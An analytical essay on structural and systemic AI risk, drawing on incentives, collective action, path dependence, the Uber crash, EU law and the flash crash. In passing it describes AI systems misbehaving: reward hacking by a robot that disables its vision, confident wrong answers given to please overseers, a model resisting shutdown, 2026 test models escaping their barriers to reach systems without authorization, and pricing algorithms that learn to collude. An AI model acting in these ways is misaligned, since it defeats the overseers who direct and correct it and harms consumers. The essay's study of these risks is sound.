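# Incentives, collective action and path dependence as sources of societal AI risk

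## Background: failures of single AI systems, and harms that no single failure explains

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a society in two broad ways. A single system may malfunction, or a single person may misuse it, and somebody could have prevented the harm by repairing the system or stopping the person. Harm can also arise when many companies, customers and governments build and use AI at once, each responding to market incentives, to rivals, and to earlier decisions that have become too hard to reverse. Society may then end up worse off even if every system works as its maker promised. The main ideas for understanding this second kind of harm come from economics and political theory, which developed them to study pastures, fisheries and public defence long before anyone applied them to AI.

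### Accident, misuse and misalignment

An accident is harm from behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office robot that is rewarded for moving a box across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its way because the reward gives the vase no value. Real accidents are often more mundane. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, lists legal briefs that cite non-existent precedents and a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

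Misuse is harm that a user intends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The system may work perfectly in such a case. The developer can defend against misuse by training the system to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, or restricting who gets access.

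Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues describe a system that satisfies its human overseers with confident answers it "knows" are wrong. They use "knows" loosely, to include a bias the system picked up in training. The line between misalignment and accidents is blurry. Amodei and colleagues also imagined a robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. They called this an accident, but a reader could as easily call it misalignment.

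Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in the Lawfare essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that discussions of accidents and misuse tend to stop at the last step before the harm, where a system misbehaved or a person abused it. The same is true of discussions of misalignment. This focus leads people to propose retraining the system or punishing the user. Those are often the right responses, but they don't explain why a company released the system in that state or why nobody was left to catch the error.

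### An invented case

Suppose five firms sell software that reads doctors' referral letters and ranks patients by urgency. The contracts allow two wrong rankings per hundred letters, and all five tools stay within that limit. Nobody misuses the tools, and none has a hidden aim.

At first each firm tests a new version for twelve months, and each hospital employs nurses who reread the letters and catch most of the wrong rankings. Then one firm releases its new version after three months and wins customers from the others, who cut their own tests to three months to keep up. The new versions still get no more than two letters in a hundred wrong, but the errors now fall mostly on patients with rare illnesses, which only a long test would have revealed. The hospitals see that the tools are right 98 times in 100 and dismiss the nurses, since a hospital that keeps them has higher costs than its neighbours.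 A few years later, patients with rare illnesses all over the country are waiting too long. The hospitals want their nurses back, but the nurses have found other work, the courses that trained them have closed, and the appointment systems no longer run without the software.

One could fairly blame the specification, because the contracts should have set a separate limit for rare illnesses. That still leaves the question of why no firm adopted the stricter limit by itself. A firm that did so would have had to test for longer, and would have lost orders to the other four.

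### Losses that fall on others

Each firm's incentives are part of the explanation. An actor's payoff is how much it values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, whether money, safety or reputation. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. When a firm cuts nine months of testing, its payoff includes the savings and the extra orders, but a patient bears the harm of a late diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because the product costs less to develop than it costs society. They add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace, and the harm to these patients is all three.

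Amodei and colleagues compared a vase broken by a robot to an externality, but the two problems need different remedies. The robot's designers can add the vase to its reward. A firm's rewards come from the market rather than an engineer, so changing its incentives means changing what it pays for or earns, for instance through a law that makes it liable for late diagnoses.

### Choices that are sensible one by one

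Overfishing is a familiar example of the next mechanism. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground. An extra day at sea each week brings a boat 10 more units of catch, but it thins the stock and reduces the fleet's later catches by 20, or 2 per boat. An owner who adds the day gains 10 and loses 2 by doing so, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten add it, each gains 10 and loses 20.

The ten owners are then in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An owner who stays in port while the others fish gives up 10 to save 2. An equilibrium can be good, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. The fleet's is bad because the owners also face a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Dagger's *Free Riders* explains the overuse of fishing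 banks and grazing land this way and gives the ecologist Garrett Hardin's remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". For the fleet, that could mean a limit on days at sea that binds every boat.

More information would not be enough to solve the boat owners' problem, because they may all understand the arithmetic and still go out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes collective action problems like this one from coordination problems, in which people want the same thing but lack information. For example, two friends who have gone to different cathedrals to meet each other need only a telephone.

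The five software firms are in the same position only if they themselves lose. Suppose news of the late diagnoses makes hospitals distrust all such software, and sales fall for everyone. Each firm would then have been better off if all five had kept the long test, yet each gained by cutting its own, which makes it a collective action problem. If sales hold up and only patients suffer, the firms have no such problem among themselves, though the externality is as large as before. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about climate change. Nations that persist over time will all end up worse off if none restrains its emissions, but old and rich individuals will not, because most of the harm falls on the young and the future poor.

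The remedy depends partly on whom firms are harming, because they have a reason of their own to accept a common rule only if they are harming one another. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside write in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that competition could push people to deploy unsafe AI "despite this being in no one's best interest". The claim that it serves no one's interest would be false of a developer that expects to win the market and escape most of the damage.

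### A worked model of dismissals

The hospitals' decision to dismiss staff has a close relative in economics. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, modelled firms that replace workers with AI while depending on workers as customers. Handing one task to AI saves a firm

s = w − c,

where w is the wage and c the cost of the AI. The dismissed worker then has less to spend, and the firms in that sector together lose sales worth

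ℓ = λ(1 − η)w,

where λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the sector's goods, and η the share of the lost wage that a new job or public benefits replace. With N identical firms, the firm that dismisses the worker keeps the whole saving s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest.

In the paper's illustrative example, AI costs 30% of the wage, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. For a wage of 100, the saving is then 70 and the lost sales are 35. If there are five firms, each counts only 7 of those 35 when deciding how much to automate. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k, so a firm stops when the added difficulty offsets the gain. Each firm acting alone automates a share (70 − 7)/k of its tasks. If the owners decided together to maximize their joint profits, they would stop at (70 − 35)/k. The five firms thus automate 1.8 times as much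 as would maximize their owners' profits, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of firms grows. A monopolist would automate the most profitable amount, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

Foresight does not help in this model, because automating at the higher rate is a dominant strategy, the best choice for a firm whatever the others do. Dominant strategies of this kind lead to a Nash equilibrium, and here also to a collective action problem. The number of actors matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of draining a meadow, which two neighbours can agree to do but a thousand cannot, since each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

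These results all follow from assumptions, and the assumption about η matters most. If new jobs replaced all the lost wages, η would be 1, ℓ would be zero, and the firms would automate exactly as much as they should. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that new kinds of work have usually made up for automation in the past, and they treat it as an open question whether that will continue. So the model shows how rational firms could damage themselves, but it cannot establish that they are doing so now.

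### Decisions that are hard to take back

Two hospitals may have the same software, prices and patients today and still act differently because of what each did five years ago. The one that kept its nurses can return to full checking within a week, while the one that dismissed them would have to recruit from a shrunken profession, pay for training and work more slowly than its neighbours in the meantime. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Hospitals that dismissed their nurses would probably have kept them if the errors on rare illnesses had come to light first. These hospitals may now be in lock-in, a state that is very difficult to leave even for a better alternative, and a law restoring the twelve-month test would not bring the nurses back.

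Some of this is already visible in deployed systems. Bengio and colleagues observe that problems are hard to fix once a system is in use, because fixing them disrupts the operations that rely on it. They also report a worry, which they call highly speculative so far, that people who rely on AI will lose the skill to oversee it.

### Events with both kinds of cause

Real events are seldom as easy to classify as invented ones. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars was in a fatal crash, which commentators first treated as a plain accident and blamed on the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure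 to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. On this account, the crash resulted both from a technical fault that could have been avoided by leaving the brake on and from the pressures on the people who built the car.

A respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made a similar point about suicides in which a chatbot had played a part. The respondent thought competition was a major factor because it rewards companies whose chatbots keep users talking by telling them what they want to hear. This is one anonymous person's judgement, and testing it would require evidence from inside the companies. There are fewer clear real cases than clear mechanisms. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that let AI systems act on their own, describes the structural risks of such systems, roughly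 those that lie in relations among many actors, as mostly theoretical so far.

One event can have both kinds of cause, so it is not much use to argue over which category it belongs in. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a separate category for risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries. The labels also differ in what they imply about blame. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was at fault.

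It is more useful to ask what needs explaining and what would prevent a repetition. An error in one tool explains why one patient's letter ended up at the bottom of the pile, and the tool's maker can correct it. The explanation for why so many such errors now reach patients also has to include the short tests, the dismissals and the cost of going back, none of which would change if one tool were corrected.

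## Structural risk and the test that separates it from individual failure

Correcting one of the five software tools would have left most of the misranked patients waiting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk from AI to describe this kind of problem. Social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, and "agency" for what a particular person decides. Analysts who discuss misuse usually look for a malicious individual to deter or shut out. When they discuss accidents, they look for an engineer who should have been more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both approaches stop at the last step before the harm, although the causes often go back much further. Their objection also applies to the search for a single person at fault.

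Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Train schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain states into a general war. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example works better as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof of one.

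### Influence in both directions

AI can change the structure in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track an enemy's missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its arsenal to a first strike and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. A resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it was not yet clear how plausible this was. They also gave less dramatic examples, such as AI favouring big companies until markets become monopolies, or making data so cheap to collect that privacy erodes.

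The influence also runs from structure to AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Policymakers like Work know that such weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. If one misfired, the event would look like an ordinary accident, but military rivalry would be part of the reason anyone had deployed the weapon.

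Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps these two directions and adds a third class for cases where they reinforce each other:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are conditions that exist before the dangerous system does. One of Kilian's examples is the software community's norm of publishing code openly, which may lead a developer to release a powerful model whose safeguards others can strip out.
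- **Antecedent AI system causes** begin with the technology. Kilian's main example is the recommendation algorithms of social media, which many people believe have pushed users towards more extreme content.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** have no clear beginning. Companies hurry their releases for fear of rivals, governments invest more for fear of other governments, and the investment intensifies the competition between companies.

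Kilian admits that deciding what came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. A bigger difficulty is that the classes sort risks by origin but don't establish whether a risk is structural. For example, Kilian counts the use of an AI system to design a bioweapon as an antecedent AI system cause, but this is a standard case of misuse, which someone could prevent by stopping the user or improving the system's safeguards. A classification like this needs a separate test for whether a risk is structural.

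### The counterfactual test

By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural to the extent that it would stay at about the same level if one agent behaved differently. People who think in terms of accidents and misuse assume that such a change could greatly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that many different people could set off the avalanche, so preventing it would mean stopping every one of them.

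Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, by Shah, Dafoe and colleagues, gave a stricter version. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among multiple people, organizations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior, aligning one system better or tightening one system's safety controls.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test also concerns the level of risk, while DeepMind's definition concerns a particular harm. Suppose a skier sets off an avalanche on Tuesday. Keeping that skier at home would have prevented it, so the avalanche was not a structural harm under DeepMind's definition. But keeping the skier at home would have done almost nothing to reduce the risk of avalanches on that slope over the winter, so that risk is structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Both conclusions are reasonable, but people can easily misunderstand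 each other if they don't say whether they mean the event or the continuing risk.

The DeepMind paper also describes structural risks more loosely. One diagram defines them as those where "no single agent is at fault". Later, the paper describes them as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that develop so slowly that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them. These descriptions don't cover the same cases. If dozens of trading programs set one another off and caused a crash within seconds, repairing any one of them might not have prevented it, but nobody would have had time to react. The paper's examples of structural risks also include the possibility that AI systems are conscious and that people would owe them ethical treatment. That doesn't seem to be a harm from interactions among many agents. In places the category seems to include whatever did not fit under misuse,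 misalignment or mistakes.

### Why DeepMind's strategy leaves structural risks out

Shah and colleagues define structural risks but exclude them from their strategy. They say this category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it often needs its own approach. AI developers are also badly placed to deal with these risks, because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions. People may disagree about what would count as a solution, so these risks are a matter for political discussion, and a single technical fix is unlikely.

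These reasons all concern who can act and by what means. None of them implies that structural harms are unlikely or mild. The paper also leaves out mistakes by AI systems, but in that case it does argue about likelihood, claiming that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. It makes no such argument about structural risks.

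The exclusion is defensible in a paper about technical research, and Shah and colleagues say that technical work is only half of the picture. They say broad agreement on standards is also needed to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They expect some of their work to help indirectly, because if developers can align a model with any target they choose, governments will be able to regulate the target, even when they can specify it only loosely. But a company that followed this strategy perfectly would still do little about the pressures on itself or its competitors.

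### Which changes count

The test is less objective than it sounds, because the answer depends on which changes count. In the invented hospital case, a health minister could have ordered all five firms to keep testing for twelve months. The minister is one person, so on a literal reading of the test the late diagnoses were not structural. But if only tiny changes count, such as a nurse rereading one more letter a day, nearly every large harm is structural.

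A sensible reading leaves out people who can change the rules for everyone, since using that power is how one would solve a structural problem. It also has to allow for replacement, because a manager who refuses to shorten the tests changes nothing if the firm promptly hires another who agrees.

Replacement matters between firms too, and one can put rough numbers on it. Suppose each of the five firms has a fifth of the market, and one of them returns to the long test, which removes all the harm from its own tool. If it keeps all its customers, the total harm falls by a fifth. If nine-tenths of its customers leave for the other four firms, the total falls by only 2%. In general, a firm with market share m that loses a fraction d of its business to less careful rivals reduces the harm by

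m(1 − d).

When d is close to 1, the firm's restraint achieves almost nothing, because its rivals take over the work it gave up. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe this situation. When m is close to 1, as it would be for a monopolist, one firm's decision determines whether the harm occurs, and the harm is not structural.

The awkward case is the one in which d is zero but m is small. Each firm can then cure its own part of the harm without losing a customer, yet four-fifths of the total remains whatever any one firm does. Judged only by what one actor can change, this harm would look structural, and so would any collection of unrelated faults. The requirement that the harm arise from interactions among the actors is therefore an essential part of DeepMind's definition. (There are also harms to which so many people contribute that no contribution is decisive, even if nobody replaces anybody.)

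### Category or perspective

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, recommends treating structure primarily as a perspective. One can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, for incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. On this view, one can ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures, but it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

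Others have wanted to treat structural risk as a category. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wrote in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that he thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is structural in the way that climate change is. *Clarifications* warns against stating this kind of proportion, though Krueger recommends it as a good primer. Kilian concedes that these risks can be framed more clearly as a perspective, but still divides them into classes.

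The perspective seems better for explaining an event, because people using it don't have to choose between a technical cause and a structural one. It is less useful for dividing up work. Shah and colleagues needed a boundary, even a blurry one, to decide which risks their strategy would cover. An estimate of how far the risk would fall if one actor changed can serve both purposes, since people can use it to compare risks and to draw a line wherever their task requires.

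Clarke later lost some enthusiasm for the concept. In a comment under the post, he wrote that it mostly introduced unnecessary abstraction. By then he thought the important point was that things can go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of these.

### Whether the label excuses anyone

Krueger objected mainly to treating accidents and misuse as the only kinds of AI risk, rather than to the words themselves. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large personal benefit. He argued that "accident" suggests an unpredictable result and "misuse" suggests a supervillain, so people who recognize only these two kinds of risk will overlook reckless or negligent deployment, which he considers the normal case.

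Several commenters understood the word "accident" differently. One replied that an industrial "accident" usually makes him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Another, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes still agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. He would not use either term if two countries at war each had AI systems that did what their generals wanted and humanity died in the crossfire.

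Shah replied that "structural" lets people off more easily than "accident" does. Krueger conceded that there was a rhetorical argument against "structural", but he thought that avoiding the term would lead people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

This dispute is partly about connotations, on which English speakers evidently differ. But people can be at fault even if the counterfactual test shows that their restraint would have done little good. A comment under *Clarifications* lists the grades of culpability that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness, negligence and accident. These grades depend on what someone wanted, knew or should have known, whereas the test measures how much good their restraint would have done. All five software firms may have been negligent when they cut their tests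 to three months, even if none of them alone could have protected most of the patients. DeepMind's phrase about no single agent being at fault blurs this distinction, though its longer definition keeps it.

### Organizations and drift

Organizations fall between a single system and a whole society, and the test can give a different result for an organization than for the people in it. Replacing one employee may leave the risk unchanged, while changing how the company works would remove it. Kilian's framework has three levels (micro, organized groups and global), but it puts individuals and companies together at the micro level. This test works better if they are kept separate.

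Companies can become dangerous without anyone deciding they should. In organizational drift, everyday practice moves away from the safe procedure in steps that each seem minor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalization of deviance, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals after earlier flights. The shuttle kept returning safely, so they came to accept damage that the original design did not allow for.

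Drift can result from competition, if each shortcut saves money that rivals are also saving. It can also occur in an organization with no rivals, as at NASA, where budgets and launch schedules created pressure. A pattern of small compromises inside a company is therefore not enough to show that competition caused them.

### The 2018 Uber crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a standard example in writing about structural risk, but secondary accounts have often got it wrong. *Clarifications* says a passenger died, but Herzberg was a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The only person in Uber's test car was its safety operator, who was unhurt. The most reliable account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates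 accidents without assigning blame. It was published nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay.

According to the NTSB, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and avoiding the collision by then required harder braking than its design permitted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave a simpler account, in which the car detected her in time and crashed because engineers had switched off an oversensitive emergency brake.

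The car also had two braking systems. Uber's own software suppressed braking for one second after it recognized an emergency, so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because its design ruled out full braking that would only make a collision less severe.

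Volvo, which made the car, had fitted a separate emergency brake, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17, its brake avoided the collision, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in the result. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's brake available during automated driving, so the incompatibility was evidently fixable.

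These technical reasons don't rule out the motive that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, since unnecessary braking could also make a poor impression on a new chief executive. But the technical reasons came from companies with a stake in the outcome, and the story about the chief executive relied on earlier reporting, so neither should be given much weight.

By DeepMind's definition, this death was not a structural harm. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. So a change in one person's behaviour might well have saved Herzberg.

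Replacing the operator might not have removed the risk, because another person in the same seat might easily have drifted into the same habits. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received an award for her performance. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company could review its operators' behavior but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

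The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put safety first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also object to focusing on the last causal step, but most of the chain Sumwalt describes lies inside one company. That company could have chosen differently. Fortune reported that other firms, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators. The market evidently did not force every firm to use only one, though Uber's unit, which feared closure, may have felt more pressure than Cruise did.

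Some of the causes lay outside Uber. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated cars, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. Even if Uber had behaved perfectly, those gaps would have remained for every other company testing there. The crash is thus mainly evidence of organizational failure, with weak regulation as a contributing factor. It is weaker evidence of how competition affects safety than its popularity as an example suggests.

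### The test intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google gained unauthorized access to computer systems. Each intrusion, considered alone, looks like a failure of an individual system. A model went beyond its task and the test barriers did not contain it, so a better-behaved model or a tighter barrier would have prevented that intrusion.

The argument for a structural cause is that this happened at four competing companies, and competition could plausibly weaken precautions at all of them. Building a properly sealed test environment takes time, and a company that delays its release to build one may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. If so, fixing one company's tests would do little to reduce the risk from the other three, and that company might find it hard to maintain its precautions.

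Recurrence alone does not show that a risk is structural. AI companies can share contractors who build or run their tests, so one contractor's mistake could cause intrusions at several companies. Correcting the mistake at the contractor would protect them all, which one would not expect of a structural risk. Companies can also make similar configuration errors separately, such as leaving open a network connection they believe is closed, because their engineers use similar tools and methods. A company gains nothing from such an error, so publicizing it should do much to fix it. The first disclosure also gives every other company a reason to search its own records, which can make a long-standing problem look like a sudden increase.

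Evidence about what the companies knew beforehand would help decide between these explanations. If engineers at several companies with different contractors had warned that the barriers were weak, and managers had gone ahead to meet a release date, that would suggest that competition was the cause. Competition would be a poor explanation if the intrusions followed a particular contractor and also occurred at research institutes with nothing to sell. If intrusions continued after everyone had learned how to prevent them, ignorance could no longer explain them, although the training pauses that followed the intrusions complicate any before-and-after comparison. Without such evidence, a common structural cause is a reasonable hypothesis, but shared contractors and similar errors could explain the same pattern.

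## Two meanings of systemic risk: large scale, and failure through connections

European AI law uses "systemic" for risks of harm on a very large scale. People who study banks use it for risks that arise from the connections between the parts of a system. For example, a contractor shared by several AI companies can pass one mistake on to all of them, whether or not they compete. The two meanings overlap because connected failures are often large, but a risk can fit either meaning without fitting the other.

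### The definition in European law

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the terms used in the EU's AI Act, limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. Their capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

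This definition is based on what a model can do. According to the Act's preamble, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The five referral tools in the invented hospital case delay diagnoses all over the country, but they would probably fall outside the definition because ranking letters does not require a frontier model.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more concrete. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its chapter on safety and security. As CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out, developers who follow the Code must always assess four specified risks:

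- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A single model could cause almost any of these risks, even though the law treats them as systemic. A terrorist who gets help with a pathogen from one model is misusing it, and so is a criminal who uses one to attack a power grid. A model that resists being shut down is misaligned. Manipulation is less clear-cut, because public opinion could also shift gradually as people talk to dozens of different models. But the Code describes a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which suggests that some person or model is causing it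 deliberately.

According to the Code, one feature that contributes to systemic risk is that a small number of actors or events can trigger it. This is nearly the opposite of the counterfactual test, under which a risk is structural if changing one actor would leave the risk much the same.

The origin of a risk can also change while its legal label stays the same. If only one model can help an amateur obtain a pathogen, its developer can remove the risk by withholding it, but once five companies offer such models, no single company can remove the risk by withholding its own.

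The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* mentions chain reactions, collusion between models and interactions with other AI systems. It also asks developers to look for further risks, and gives concentration of power and threats to economic security as examples. But it treats all of these as aspects of risks "stemming from the model", which each developer assesses for its own product. A developer can test whether copies of its model collude with one another, but would find it much harder to test how its model interacts with those of four competitors in a real market.

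### How finance uses the word

Scale matters in finance too. The European Central Bank's 2010 definition, quoted in BSI Economics' *In search of a definition of systemic risk*, requires instability severe enough to stop the financial system from working properly and to damage growth and welfare. *The concept of systemic risk*, a review of many such definitions, proposes one that also describes how the damage happens, with a shock setting off built-up imbalances and the trouble spreading until the financial system no longer functions well and the rest of the economy suffers.

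Failure can spread by contagion, as when bank A fails to repay bank B, and the loss leaves B unable to repay bank C. Banks that owe each other nothing can also fail together if they have a common exposure. For example, three banks that hold the same kind of mortgage will all lose money when house prices fall.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the scientific committee of the EU body that watches for such dangers, name common exposures and interconnectedness among five sources of systemic risk. The other three are liquidity mismatches (a bank owes money on demand but has lent it out for years), heavy borrowing, and a lack of substitutes for a critical service. Their example of missing substitutes is a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024.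 (The report says 2025, apparently by mistake.)

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that widespread use of similar AI models could aggravate four of these five sources, though they don't estimate by how much. Regulators' usual stress tests would not capture this danger well, since they rely partly on tables of what banks owe one another. Two banks with no dealings with each other could fail on the same day because they use the same flawed model. The report adds that uniformity is an old problem, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks.

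Some writers on AI have adopted the sense of "systemic" that refers to how a harm arises. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) reserve the word for harms that come mainly from building AI into social, economic and physical infrastructure, and that spread through feedback. One example is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people consume more of it. The paper doesn't count data centers' direct use of electricity and water as systemic, even though the amounts are huge.

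*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) combines the two senses. It defines systemic risk by the extent of the damage but studies only risks that emerge when AI systems interact. It points out that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well. This can happen because the components react to one another or all depend on the same thing.

### The flash crash of 2010

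On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and then recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

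According to the regulators, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, and they soon began selling the contracts to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived.

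At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to rise. According to Darius and colleagues, a system with only reinforcing feedback tends to be unstable, while one that also has dampening feedback can settle. The rule of selling in proportion to volume created reinforcing feedback, and the pause interrupted it.

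Some components may not have been sound. Earlier that year the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and with attention to the price. A more careful order on 6 May might have prevented the crash, which suggests an individual failure. There was also some misuse by Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who was active that day and later pleaded guilty to manipulating this market with large orders that he meant to cancel. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

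The high-frequency traders are a better example of parts that were working properly. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that these traders did not cause the crash and did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their usual trading made the fall worse. The five-second pause is further evidence that the interaction mattered, because it seems to have stopped the fall without repairing any of the programs.

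Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage, with prices quickly returning to normal and few institutions affected. So the 2010 crash was systemic in origin, but not in the scale of its effect on the wider economy. They warn that AI could spread such crashes beyond high-frequency traders by making other parts of the financial system react faster.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

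Interaction can also do harm slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices as rival sellers in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and tracked the resulting profits. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, two programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing firms.

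The programs had also learned to sustain these prices. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its own price in response, which made the undercutting unprofitable. Both then gradually returned to the high price. With four programs instead of two, the share of the extra profit was lower but still 56%.

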